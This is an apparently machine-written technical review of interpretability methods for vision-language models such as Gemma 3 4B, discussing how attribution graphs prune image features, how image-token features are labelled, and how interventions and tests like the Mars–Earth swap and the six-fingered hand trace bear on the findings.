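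Yang and colleagues also group similar features, but they do it by hand after pruning, when the lost nodes can no longer be recovered. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) merged before pruning. They used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of three vision transformers without a language model, and averaged each feature over all the tokens of an image. This cut the time needed to calculate the edges by a factor of about 200, to a few seconds per image, because they needed one backward pass per feature instead of one per feature at each position.

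The same shortcut should work for transcoder graphs. With attention frozen, a single backward pass from the sum of one feature's preactivations at fifty positions gives the edges into that sum. A cap of 7,500 merged features could then cover many more of the active nodes for about the same computation. But positive and negative contributions would cancel inside a merged node, and the graph would not show the cancellation.

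Kim and colleagues tested their circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs by keeping only the selected features and setting the rest to their typical values. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, their best method preserved between 82 and 94 percent of the model's score for the right category, compared with 27 to 30 percent for randomly chosen features. A merged graph can therefore describe how a model classifies a picture. All the variants they compared used merged features, so the test doesn't show that merging works better than keeping positions separate.

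Merging over the whole image also discards the location of each feature. This matters little for a question about which animal the picture shows, but it makes the graph useless for a question about what is to the left of the otter. To map important regions, Damianos and colleagues instead added up the contributions of all features in all layers for each patch, which preserves the location but not what the model detected there.

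A compromise would be to merge only within regions. Gemma 3's 16 × 16 grid divides into sixteen blocks of 4 × 4 tokens. If a feature has an influence of 0.002 at each position, merging a block gives 0.032, which is close to the 0.05 of a text node. Regions that follow object outlines would be easier to interpret, but finding the outlines would require another model, whose mistakes would become part of the explanation.

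### A separate budget for the image

Another remedy is to prune image and text nodes separately, keeping 80 percent of the influence in each group. In the example, this leaves eight text nodes and 200 image nodes, for a total of 208 instead of 160, and the image's share stays at 50 percent. The cutoff should be a share of influence rather than a number of nodes. If the prompt asks for 20 + 30 and the photograph is irrelevant, a quota of 1,000 image nodes would fill the graph with noise. Even then, the graph has to display each group's total influence, or the reader can't tell that the image hardly mattered.

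Recording what pruning removed might be better still. For every remaining feature, the program could add one node for the sum of the pruned image contributions and another for the sum of the pruned text contributions. The "sea animal" feature would then have five image edges totalling 1.0, a text edge of 2.4 and a remainder of 3.0 labelled "other image features". This would take almost no extra computation, because the backward pass for that feature has already computed its edges from every active source. The reader still wouldn't know what the other features represent, but would see that most of the input came from the image.

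### Testing the nodes that pruning removed

The most direct check on pruning is to remove the pruned image features from the model itself and see whether the answer changes. Damianos and colleagues ran a related test in which they set the 1, 5 or 10 most important patches to zero. In their examples, this lowered the probability of the traced word more than removing the patches chosen with sparse autoencoders did. But it tests only the highest-ranked patches. A test of pruning would remove the lowest-ranked ones, for instance the 200 patches with the least influence, and check that the probability stays the same.

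The features have to be removed as a group. If twenty patches all show fur, removing any one of them may change nothing because the other nineteen are enough, but removing all twenty could still ruin the answer.

Group tests are harder to interpret, however, because removing thousands of features can put the model into a state that never occurs normally. Kim and colleagues found that removing their best circuits destroyed nearly all of the score for the right category, but removing randomly chosen features destroyed 78 to 90 percent of it. A drop in performance therefore means little unless it is compared with the drop from removing a random group of the same size. The result can also depend on whether a feature is set to zero, to its average or to its value on another picture. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways such experiments often differ and shows,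 for three circuits from earlier research, that the results depend heavily on these details. An answer that survives several kinds of replacement is fairly good evidence that the pruned features weren't needed.

### Doesn't the model have more image tokens than it needs?

Losing most of the image nodes might be harmless if most image tokens are redundant, and there is good evidence of redundancy. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that about 40 percent of the image tokens in the models it studied are almost the same for every picture. The paper calls those that attract attention without carrying information about the image "sinks", and those that attract little attention "dead". On LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the dead tokens raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1.

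If Gemma 3 also has dead tokens, pruning them from the graph is right. But the model may not have many, because it averages sixteen patches into each token, which could mix dead patches with informative ones.

*How Much Can We Prune?* (Cho, Borse and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best possible selection of image tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each image, another AI model generated roughly 34 questions with answers. The researchers then added one token at a time, choosing the one that most increased the probability of the right answers on a random fifth of the questions. On a set of 180 images, 20 percent of the tokens preserved 96 percent of the full model's performance on separate benchmark questions. This fell to 91 percent when the researchers excluded generated questions that overlapped with the benchmarks. The best existing selection method preserved 83 percent.

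These results don't validate a pruned graph, for several reasons. The simplest is that removing tokens changes the computation, while pruning a graph changes only the description of the computation. A model given a fifth of the tokens redistributes its attention and may reach the same answer differently. If five patches show the same fur, any one of them might be enough for the answer. But all five contributed to the original run, so an accurate account of it has to include them all.

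Pruning tokens also leaves far more detail than pruning a graph, because a token that stays in the model keeps all of its features in every layer. A fifth of Gemma 3's image tokens would be 51 tokens, which together would have up to 83,000 active features, more than forty times as many as a typical pruned graph. With Gemma 4's largest budget, a fifth of the tokens is 224, nearly as many as Gemma 3 has in total.

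Performance also depends on which tokens remain. When Cho and colleagues scored every candidate token on all the generated questions instead of a random fifth, the selection kept only 76 percent of the performance. They suspect that it had overfit those questions. If two such similar procedures can give such different results, there is no reason to assume that ranking features by influence picks a sufficient set.

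How much of the image a model needs also depends on the task. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) removed all image tokens after a chosen layer in models from three families. Early removal did fairly little harm to single-token answers, but it changed captions a lot. Captions came close to the originals only when the image tokens remained until the later layers. Graphs like the ones for "sea" and "otter" each explain one token, and producing one token may require less of the image than producing a whole caption.

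In another experiment, Ghosh and colleagues replaced the image tokens at a late layer with the same tokens from an earlier layer, and the meaning of the captions barely changed. The layers in between apparently contributed little by processing the image tokens. If this holds for Gemma 3, pruning can safely remove many features at image positions in the later layers, and a limited budget is better used on the early layers.

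Redundancy could still help with tracing if a researcher removes tokens before running the model. They could find 51 image tokens that preserve the answer, run Gemma 3 4B on those alone and trace that run. The image would have a fifth as many active features and about one twenty-fifth as many possible edges between them, so a cap of 7,500 would discard far less. The graph would explain how the model answers from a reduced image, so the researcher would have to compare the reduced run with the original, for example by checking whether the same features are active at the text positions.

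## How can a feature that fires on an image token be given a meaning?

A pruned graph of Gemma 3 4B can still contain almost 2,000 features, and each is identified only by a number until somebody works out what it responds to. The usual method is to collect the pictures that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they have in common. This is slower and less certain than interpreting features on text, because it is often unclear which part of a picture activated the feature.

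Researchers can interpret a text feature by reading the words it fires on. If a feature is most active on "otter", "seal" and "walrus", it probably stands for sea mammals, and the surrounding sentences help to confirm or correct the guess. But if a feature fires on image token 137, they have only a position in the 16 × 16 grid and a vector of 2,560 numbers. If the photograph shows fur, water and part of a paw at that position, the feature could stand for any of these, or for something elsewhere in the picture.

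### Top-activating images and attention maps

Yang and colleagues ran the model on 18,000 pictures from ImageNet, 10,000 from the Cauldron and 10,000 passages of text. For each feature in a graph, they recorded how often, how strongly and at which positions it fired, and collected the examples that activated it most strongly. Human experts then used these examples to interpret the features.

To find out where a token's information came from, they computed an attention-rollout map for every image token. Rollout combines the attention patterns of the last $K$ layers of the SigLIP encoder. In each layer, they selected the heads with the most concentrated attention and averaged their attention matrices. They then added the identity matrix, which represents the information that stays at its own position, and rescaled each row to add up to 1. The product of the resulting matrices is the map:

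$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)}\,\tilde{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\tilde{A}^{(L-K+1)}$$

Row $i$ of $R$ estimates how much position $i$ draws on every other position. (Yang and colleagues print the factors in the opposite order, probably by mistake.)

For example, suppose a picture has only two patches, the otter's head and some water. In each of two layers, the head attends only to itself, while the water gives 60 percent of its attention to the head. Adding the identity and rescaling gives a row of (0.3, 0.7) for the water and (1, 0) for the head. Over two layers, the water's share from the head is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, so more than half of the map for the water patch lies on the otter's head.

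Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the maps can be hard to read and sometimes fail to pick out the relevant region. One reason may be that each map belongs to a token, not a feature. Up to 1,632 features can be active on one image token across the 34 layers, and they all share its map, whether they respond to fur or to water. The map also covers only the encoder. Gemma's image tokens keep exchanging information in the language model, so by layer 20 a token may contain information from places that its map doesn't show. A more specific test would be to cover parts of the picture one at a time and see when the feature's activation falls.

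Yang and colleagues examined only the features in their graphs, out of 5.6 million in their dictionaries, because of the computing time and storage required. Computing the activations of about 1,000 features took 20 hours on an H100 processor, sixty times as long as computing a graph. The attention maps for all 28,000 pictures took another two hours and filled about 2 terabytes. Automatic labelling would save human effort, but they consider the current methods too expensive. Kravets and colleagues estimate that relabelling a dictionary for the smaller Gemma 2 2B would take around half a million requests to a language model.

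For the sea otter graph, Yang and colleagues added 30 pictures of sea otters to the collection. This took almost no extra time, and they report that it made the features much easier to interpret. But it could also bias the labels. A feature for wet fur might have a dog, a seal and a beaver among its top pictures in the general collection. With 30 sea otters added, the top ten could all be sea otters, and the feature would look more specific than it is. Adding seals, beavers and wet dogs as well would help distinguish a sea otter feature from a wet fur feature.

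### When position and content don't match

An image token's position doesn't reliably indicate its content, because attention and pooling in the encoder mix information from different patches. Some encoders also use certain patches to store information about the whole picture. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), these patches have unusually large vectors and appear mostly in uniform areas such as backgrounds. They lose information about their own pixels and position, and they attract so much attention that they distort attention maps. A feature for "otter" could therefore fire most strongly on a patch of empty water.

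Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested how stable these outlier patches are in CLIP. They cropped each picture twice, shifting the second crop by one patch in each direction, and compared only the patches that appeared in both. They measured how far the attention on these patches would have to move to turn one crop's pattern into the other's. In the smallest of the three CLIP encoders they tested, the average distance was 5.4 patches for attention on outliers and 2.5 for attention on other patches. The outliers thus moved between crops even though the content was almost the same.

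Ro and colleagues also applied the same test to individual SAE features. For each feature, they took the five pictures that activated it most and measured how far its activations moved between the two crops. The largest group of features stayed with the content, but other distinct groups moved a lot. The features that stayed with the content mainly carried fine spatial detail, while the others carried information about the whole scene.

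Shifting the crop would be a useful test for transcoder features in Gemma 3, where a 56-pixel shift moves the content by exactly one image token. If a feature's activation moves with the content, it makes sense to label the feature from the patch. If the activation jumps elsewhere, the label should come from the whole picture.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) did not find CLIP's pattern in a small version of DINOv2. In Swin-S, which processes images at several resolutions, the outlier tokens held fine details of appearance, and the normal tokens kept most of the spatial information.

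### A localisation test

Kravets and colleagues measured how well position and content match in vision-language models trained with their VISTA adapter, which makes image tokens easier for text-trained SAEs to reconstruct. They used photographs from COCO, a dataset that marks each object with a box. At every layer, they took the three features with the highest activations and looked up their existing labels, which came from text. A language model discarded labels that didn't name an object in the picture. For the rest, the researchers checked whether the token with the highest activation was inside the right object's box:

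| Vision encoder | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |

With CLIP and Gemma 2 2B, four out of five features were most active outside the object they were named after. That would be no better than chance if the boxes around the objects covered a fifth of the picture on average. Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's low score to its training, which matches whole pictures with captions and does little to make the encoder preserve the location of details. But the score more than tripled with Gemma 2 9B, so the encoder can't be the only cause.

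This test did not include SigLIP, the encoder in Gemma 3. CLIP is the closest of the three tested encoders because its training resembles SigLIP's. However, CLIP's scores run from 0.201 to 0.642, too wide a range to predict much about Gemma 3 4B.

The test may also exaggerate the problem because it uses only the token with the highest activation. Outlier tokens may be overrepresented, since their large vectors tend to produce high activations. The same bias could affect any method that starts from top-activating examples, including the one Yang and colleagues used.

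### Finding words for image tokens

Image tokens may be easier to describe in words than one would expect, given that they have no lookup table. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran language models on about three million short descriptions of image regions and stored the words' vectors at several layers. They then described each image token using the words whose vectors were closest to it. For a patch showing a clock on a church tower, the closest match was "clocks" in a phrase about a stone tower.

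GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words closest to each image token fitted the picture. It found a fitting word for 68 percent of image tokens, averaged over 15 vision-language models and all the layers studied. When the tokens were compared with the model's vocabulary instead, the figure was 32 percent for the input vectors and 24 percent for the output vectors. The difference arises partly because image tokens entering the language model mostly resemble words as represented in its middle layers, which have already taken in context. This may also help explain why SAEs trained on early-layer text reconstruct early image tokens badly.

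The standard for a match was fairly generous. The judge was shown a region that included the eight neighbouring tokens, and it accepted loosely associated words and words for something elsewhere in the picture. The last kind made up 11 to 16 percent of the interpretations. But a model whose adapter had barely begun training scored only about 12 percent, so most of the matches are not due to chance. The encoders included SigLIP, but Gemma 3 was not among the models.

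These descriptions apply to tokens, and a token usually has many active features. To label a feature, one could look up the closest words for the fifty tokens that activate it most and see which words recur. If "fur" appeared for most of them while "water" and "rock" appeared for only some, "fur" would be a reasonable first guess.

### Does a feature have only one meaning?

A label is useful only if the feature responds to roughly the same thing each time. To check this, Damianos and colleagues counted how many different tokens activated each of the 40,960 features in a layer, using 10,000 samples from Flickr30K. There were 2,413 different tokens, which appear to be words or pieces of words. Only 4 features fired for just one token, while 45 fired for all 2,413.

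| Different tokens that activate the feature | Share of features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2–20 | 36.4% |
| 21–100 | 51.4% |
| 101–500 | 9.2% |
| 501–2,412 | 2.9% |
| All 2,413 | 0.1% |

A feature can have one meaning and still fire for many words. A feature for animals, for example, should fire on "dog", "cat", "horse" and many others. If every feature belonged to a single word, the dictionary would have about 17 features per word and none for anything more general. Firing for only one word is therefore an unreasonably strict test of whether a feature has a single meaning. Damianos and colleagues rely on this test when they conclude that the features don't have single meanings and that the model represents information through overlapping sets of features.

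The test can also err by passing a feature with more than one meaning, such as one that fires only on "bank" but responds to both riverbanks and financial institutions. Because attention carries information between positions, a feature for beach scenes might fire on "the", "man" and "standing" whenever the caption describes a beach.

The count also treats weak and strong activations the same. Some of the 64 features allowed at each position may be only weakly active and contribute little to the reconstruction. Counting only activations above half of a feature's maximum would probably give much smaller numbers. The 45 features that fire for every token are a bigger problem because they are unlikely to represent anything specific, though even they may not fire every time a token appears.

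Image tokens have no words to count. A better test for both image and text tokens would be to label the feature, use the label to predict which new examples will activate it, and check the predictions. The examples should include weak activations, because a feature can look consistent in the ten images that activate it most strongly but respond to something else in images that activate it weakly.

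### Asking the model what it sees

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) labeled features without collecting any pictures. They gave Gemma 3 27B a blank white image and added one feature's decoder vector at every position in a middle layer of the vision encoder. Then they asked the model to describe the highlighted element in the image. If the feature stands for branches, for example, the model should describe branches.

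They tested this on an SAE with 8,192 features, trained on the SigLIP encoder that Gemma 3 4B also uses. For comparison, they gave the same model the five pictures that activated each feature most, with a heat map showing where the feature fired. A third method combined the two by adding the feature's vector while the model processed that feature's top pictures.

Each label was scored in two ways. For the first score, an image generator drew pictures from the label, and the score was how often such a picture activated the feature more strongly than a random photograph did. A useless label would score about 50 percent. For the second, another model marked the regions of real pictures that matched the label, and the score was the area where those regions overlapped the feature's active regions, divided by the total area the two covered together.

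| Source of the label | Generated picture beats a random one | Overlap with active regions |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a blank image | 67.5% | 0.211 |
| Top five pictures with heat maps | 79.1% | 0.198 |
| Both | 83.8% | 0.203 |

Steering alone gave worse labels by the first measure, but the labels did depend on the feature, because the score fell to 43.9 percent when Ferrando and colleagues added random vectors of the same length instead. Larger language models gave better labels. However, the largest, Gemma 3 27B, described a bird in flight when shown the blank image with nothing added, while the 4B and 12B versions correctly described an empty white space.

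Steering did help with a common mistake in picture-based labels, which is to name an animal when the feature responds to the background. For one feature, the model described a bird perched on a branch from the top pictures, while steering produced a description of intertwined branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in their overlap scores. In 125 cases, the label from pictures with heat maps named an animal where steering had described a background. When they covered everything except the active patches, this happened in only 23 cases. People who look at whole pictures with attention maps may make the same mistake, so the otter graph could contain water or seaweed features labeled as animals.

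Automatic labels still leave many features unexplained. Ferrando and colleagues chose the best of the three labels for each feature, but kept only about 5,000 of the 7,690 features that were ever active because the others didn't reach the minimum scores.

Nobody has yet reported using this method on the transcoders in Gemma 3's language model, where it would work somewhat differently. In late layers, changing the image positions may have little effect on the answer, so the model might not mention the added feature. A transcoder feature also reads one thing and writes another. If it detects fur and writes "animal", steering with its decoder vector should produce the label "animal", while its top pictures would all show fur. Having both labels could help distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result, which Yang and colleagues found hard to do for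 sums shown in pictures.

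## What have the traces found, and do interventions confirm it?

The traces of Gemma 3 4B plausibly explain how the model names a planet or an animal, but the published interventions barely test these explanations. Yang and colleagues describe one intervention and give no success rate, and Damianos and colleagues show examples but report no averages. Experiments on other vision-language models, most of them done without dictionaries, support some of the findings and cast doubt on others.

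### Mars and the space shuttle

Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars followed by the words "This is the planet", and it continued with "Mars". In their circuit, a general visual feature for planets activates more specific features, which lead to one feature that responds to both the planet's appearance and its name. This feature contributes most to the output.

Experts grouped the features by hand, and someone who expects a path from "planet" to "Mars" may sort an ambiguous feature to fit that path. Part of the tidy progression could therefore come from the sorting. Having two people group the same features independently would show how much the circuit depends on who does the grouping.

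The planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, though the picture showed neither. Yang and colleagues compare this to the way planets make people think of spacecraft, and they believe the association is purely visual. The order of the prompt supports this, because the picture came before the word "planet". The label "space shuttle" is less certain, because it comes from the pictures that activate the feature most, and a feature for outer space in general would probably have many shuttles among those pictures too. A photograph of a shuttle on a runway would help tell the two apart, since only a shuttle feature should respond to it.

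### Turning Mars into Earth

For the intervention, Yang and colleagues traced the same prompt with a picture of Earth. They then went back to the picture of Mars, suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the Earth features from the other graph. The later features and the output changed to concepts related to Earth.

Each change to a feature adds a multiple of its decoder vector $d$ to the residual stream $h$:

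$$h \leftarrow h + (v - z)\,d$$

Here $z$ is the feature's activation and $v$ is the value the researchers want it to have. Lowering a Mars feature from 4 to 0 subtracts four times its decoder vector, and raising an Earth feature from 0 to 5 adds five times the Earth feature's decoder vector.

The result shows that these features can change the answer in the expected direction. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses them as the circuit describes, because adding enough of anything related to Earth might produce "Earth" by some other route. Suppressing the Mars features and activating the Earth features in separate tests would be more informative. If suppression alone makes "Mars" unlikely, the answer depends on the Mars features. Activation alone would show only that the Earth features are sufficient for a different answer. Making the same changes to randomly chosen features would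 show how easily the output changes in general.

Yang and colleagues also ran the intervention on the replacement model and judged the result by inspection. Ameisen and colleagues found with text that a replacement model can behave quite differently from the original, so the swap might not work in Gemma 3 4B itself. Adding the same vectors to the original model's residual stream would be an easy way to check. The main text refers readers to the appendix for detailed experiments, but the appendix contains only further traces, so readers can't tell whether the swap works for most pairs of planets or just for this one.

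Mazur and colleagues ran a stricter test on image generators. They used their graphs to choose features for correcting a colour prior, a model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. These features corrected the colour more often and destroyed the object less often than features chosen only because they were active together. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, however, the features from the graphs still destroyed a third of the objects, a side effect that could easily be missed by looking at a single successful example.

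A swap of complete activations would give the Mars experiment a useful yardstick. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, ran a model on two pictures with the same question. At one layer, they replaced the residual streams at all image positions with those from the other picture. They then measured how far the probability of the other picture's answer had risen:

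$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{swapped}} - P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{other}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the probability of "Earth" is 0.01 with the picture of Mars and 0.91 with the picture of Earth. If swapping the complete activations at the image positions raises it to 0.91, the score is 1. If swapping only the Mars and Earth features raises it to 0.46, the score is 0.5, meaning the circuit captures about half of the effect. Repeating this calculation for fifty pairs of pictures would provide the missing success rate.

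### The sea otter's relatives

For the sea otter, the model was more than 90 percent confident in the first token, "sea". In the graph for the second token, "otter", Yang and colleagues found a strongly active feature for sea lions, which they attribute to the two animals' similar appearance. The feature was also in the graph for "sea", when the prompt did not yet contain that word, so the word can't have caused it. They infer that the language model may contain a purely visual space in which similar-looking things lie close together. They also found features in higher layers that respond to sea otters, seals and beavers.

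But sea otters and sea lions also both live in the sea and have names that begin with "sea". The same graph contained a feature for pictures of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, which look nothing like otters, so some features that respond to pictures evidently group animals by name. The beavers are better evidence for visual similarity because they don't live in the sea, though photographs of them also tend to show wet fur and water.

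Another feature represented the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. The graph contains information about the animal's looks, name and range, but it is hard to say how much of this the model needed. Interventions could help determine this. If the feature for animals with "sea" in their names helps to produce the first token, suppressing it should make "sea" less likely. Once the prompt contains "sea", suppressing the feature should have less effect on "otter".

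### Adding one and two

Another trace used an image of an unfinished sum such as 1 + 2. In the main text, Yang and colleagues conclude that the model calculates partly in visual space, because the intermediate layers contain a visual feature for the numeral 3 that is also active in other contexts. They also found features for ranges of digits and for patterns of modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), as earlier researchers had in text models. In the appendix, however, they point to a group of features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers, and suppose that these do the addition in semantic space.

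The model may do some of both. But a feature for 3 could also represent a result that other features calculated. The graph had several features related to 3, including one active on charts, roughly where the axis shows a 3, and another active on groups of three objects. Their presence doesn't show where the addition took place.

The sum is also a poor test because a model that was only continuing the sequence 1, 2 would answer 3 as well. A better experiment would use many sums and change one of the numbers inside the model. For example, it could replace the features for 2 with features for 5 and check whether the answer changes from 3 to 6. Repeating this at different layers would show at which layer the change stops affecting the answer, and therefore roughly where the model has finished using the original number.

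### Where do pictures and words meet?

Yang and colleagues report that features combining visual and semantic concepts appear only from about layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers, and that most earlier features respond to one or the other. Elsewhere, they say visual information is integrated around layer 15, because of the gap in reconstruction error there, and describe the visual and semantic streams as merging in the final layers. The addition trace also had lower-layer features that seemed to combine a digit's appearance with its meaning.

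These observations could both be true if the model connects pictures and words earlier for simple things such as digits than for planets and otters. But Yang and colleagues don't report how many joint features each layer has or give a rule for identifying them. They interpreted only the features in their graphs and found early features particularly hard to interpret, so joint features could look rarer in the early layers than they are. One could measure this by randomly sampling features from every layer and counting how many respond both to pictures of something and to text about it.

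Other methods support the general trend, though they don't confirm layer 20 in particular. Venhoff and colleagues found that image tokens in Gemma 2 became more like text in deeper layers. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) studied which neurons tend to be active together and found that connections between visual and textual processing increasingly concentrate around a small set of hub neurons in deeper layers. Disturbing these neurons noticeably changed the output, so the pattern is more than a correlation.

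### Five fingers instead of six

For the six-fingered hand, the model wrongly completed the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is" with 5. Yang and colleagues explain this error differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, they write that the model suppresses visual features for the digit 6 to the level of unrelated numbers, while features for hands strongly activate the "five" circuit. In the appendix, they report finding no feature for six or for six objects in the graph, and an output score for "6" no higher than for 7 or 1.

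The appendix is probably the safer guide. The graph contains only active features, so it can't show complete suppression. A low output score for "6" doesn't show suppression either, because the score would also be low if nothing had raised it. Yang and colleagues did find a direct path from the image tokens through features for five to the answer. One of these features seemed to combine the appearance of a hand with the number five. In the upper layers, the hand also activated features for the number two, perhaps because hands come in pairs. The model apparently recognised a hand and gave the usual number of fingers instead of counting them.

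This explains why the model said five, but not why the sixth finger had no effect. There are at least four possible reasons:

| Possible reason | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| The encoder doesn't represent the sixth finger | Train a classifier to tell five fingers from six using only the image tokens |
| The dictionary has no feature for six | Compare the same kind of classifier on the MLP outputs and on their reconstructions |
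| Pruning removed the feature | Search the full list of active features |
| The language model doesn't use the information | See whether the model still answers 5 when the classifier detects six fingers |

Yang and colleagues lean towards the encoder, because the addition trace contained features for groups of three and the hand trace contained nothing similar. The comparison isn't very strong, because the dictionary may have learned a feature for three but not for six. Pictures of three things are presumably more common in the training data than pictures of exactly six.

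Experiments on more pictures suggest that the language model is at least partly responsible. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with one ordinary picture and one showing an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. They tested 16 models, including Gemma 3 4B. On average, the models answered 91.6 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly for the ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent for the altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. In more than three quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number, as one would expect if they recognised the object and didn't count.

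Replacing the name of the animal or object in the question with a general term, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that a visual feature for a hand led to the answer 5. Alzahrani and colleagues also measured attention from the last position to the parts in question. In Gemma 3 4B, it was 19.6 percent higher when the answer was correct. Amplifying attention to those parts raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across the 14 open models, although the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Some of the missing evidence must therefore have been in the image tokens. If weak attention also caused the error with the six fingers, the attribution graph couldn't have shown it, because its attention patterns were frozen.

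Information about a count can reach the last position without determining the answer. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of four InternVL2 and Qwen3-VL models given pictures of one to nine objects on a white background. Most kinds of probe recovered the true number from the last text position with an F1 score above 80 percent, though the smallest model answered only 24 to 30 percent of the questions correctly.

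El-Shangiti and colleagues then shifted that model's activations away from the probe's direction for the model's answer and towards its direction for the correct answer. On pictures with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27 to 46 percent. Random directions had little effect or made the answers worse, so the result depended on the chosen direction. This doesn't prove that the model had encoded the right count, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction. The probes are better evidence of that encoding. None of the pictures showed things with an expected count, such as the five fingers of a hand, and Gemma 3 was not among the models tested.

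The encoder is therefore less likely to be the sole cause than the appendix suggests, but it could still have contributed, because a single finger is small and Gemma 3 averages sixteen patches into each image token. The simplest test would be to train a classifier on the image tokens of six-fingered hands, but nobody has reported doing so.

### Removing the highest-ranked patches

In the examples Damianos and colleagues show, removing the patches that transcoders ranked highest lowered the probability of a caption word more than removing those that SAEs ranked highest. It also raised the entropy more, meaning the model spread its prediction over more words.

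They describe these effects as stronger and more stable, but don't report averages, the number of words tested or any measure of variation. The examples alone can't show that transcoders usually choose better patches.

The ranking also doesn't use paths through an attribution graph. It is a gradient score, which estimates how the output would respond to a small change in each MLP's output. For one patch, Damianos and colleagues add up the contributions of all features $i$ in all layers $\ell$:

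$$S = \sum_{\ell}\sum_i f_i^{\ell}\,\left(d_i^{\ell}\cdot g^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $f_i^{\ell}$ is a feature's activation, $d_i^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector and $g^{\ell}$ is the gradient of the word's output score with respect to the MLP's output at that patch. For example, if two features have activations 3 and 2 and decoder vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the gradient is (0.2, −0.1), their contributions are 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, for a total of 0.8.

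However, adding up all the features makes the individual features disappear from the result:

$$\sum_i f_i^{\ell}\left(d_i^{\ell}\cdot g^{\ell}\right) = \left(\sum_i f_i^{\ell}d_i^{\ell}\right)\cdot g^{\ell} = \left(\hat{y}^{\ell}-b^{\ell}\right)\cdot g^{\ell}$$

The score depends only on the gradient and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ minus the decoder's bias $b^{\ell}$. In the example, the features add up to (5, 2), and 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 is again 0.8. The score is the same whichever features produced that vector and whichever later features they activated.

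This makes the advantage over SAEs puzzling, because both kinds of dictionary in this comparison reconstruct the same MLP outputs with almost the same FVU. If both scores use the original model's gradients, they can differ only because of reconstruction errors and biases. The difference would be easier to explain if the researchers had calculated the gradients with the dictionaries inserted in the model, but then the difference would partly reflect how each dictionary changed the model.

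An obvious baseline is to multiply the gradient by the real MLP output, which requires no dictionary. If this baseline found equally good patches, the transcoders would add nothing to the ranking. They could still help explain what the model detected in a patch, but removing whole patches doesn't test that.

### A control without random patches

Damianos and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked patches in their control, which used questions that don't need the photograph, such as "What is 20 + 30?" The probability and entropy hardly changed. They conclude that the transcoders respond to meaningful visual information and don't assign importance to images indiscriminately.

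The unchanged answers don't support this conclusion, because removing any ten patches would probably have had the same result. If the model answers "50" without using the photograph, even a random ranking passes the test. The graph shows almost no connection between the image and the answer, which is more convincing evidence because a bad method could have drawn strong edges there.

To show that the ranking is specific, an experiment would have to remove random patches in a case where the picture does affect the output. Suppose removing the ten highest-ranked patches lowers the probability of "dog" in a caption from 0.80 to 0.30. If removing ten random patches lowers it only to 0.75, the highest-ranked patches are especially important. If the probability falls to 0.35 instead, the model is just sensitive to losing parts of the picture. The random patches should also form a group shaped like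 the highest-ranked ones, because ten neighbouring patches can cover a whole dog, whereas ten scattered ones leave most of it visible.

### Can the shape of a graph reveal a hallucination?

Damianos and colleagues also tested whether the graphs of wrong answers look different. They took 150 of Gemma 3 4B's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 judged 50 answers to be correct and 100 to be hallucinated. The averages of the five graph measures are close together:

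| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes on a path | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Layers that a path spans | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Distance between the ends of a path, in tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of the feature activations | 3.748 | 3.705 |
| Share of the most active feature | 5.02% | 5.31% |

The last three differences are statistically significant but small. If the entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, it corresponds to about 42 equally active features for correct answers and 41 for hallucinated ones.

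A simple classifier that combined all five measures reached an AUC of 0.68. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing should give 0.5, but it gave 0.55 in this test, since results from such a small sample are noisy. With 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers, the classifier's AUC has a margin of error of about ±0.09 by a standard approximation. The classifier is probably better than chance but too weak to be a reliable detector, and Damianos and colleagues don't claim that it competes with existing ones.

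It is also unclear how much the graphs contributed. The entropy and the share of the most active feature depend only on activations, so calculating them requires no path tracing. The distance between tokens was the most important measure for the classifier, but it may partly reflect the length of the question or the answer. Comparing the classifier with one trained only on these lengths would test this.

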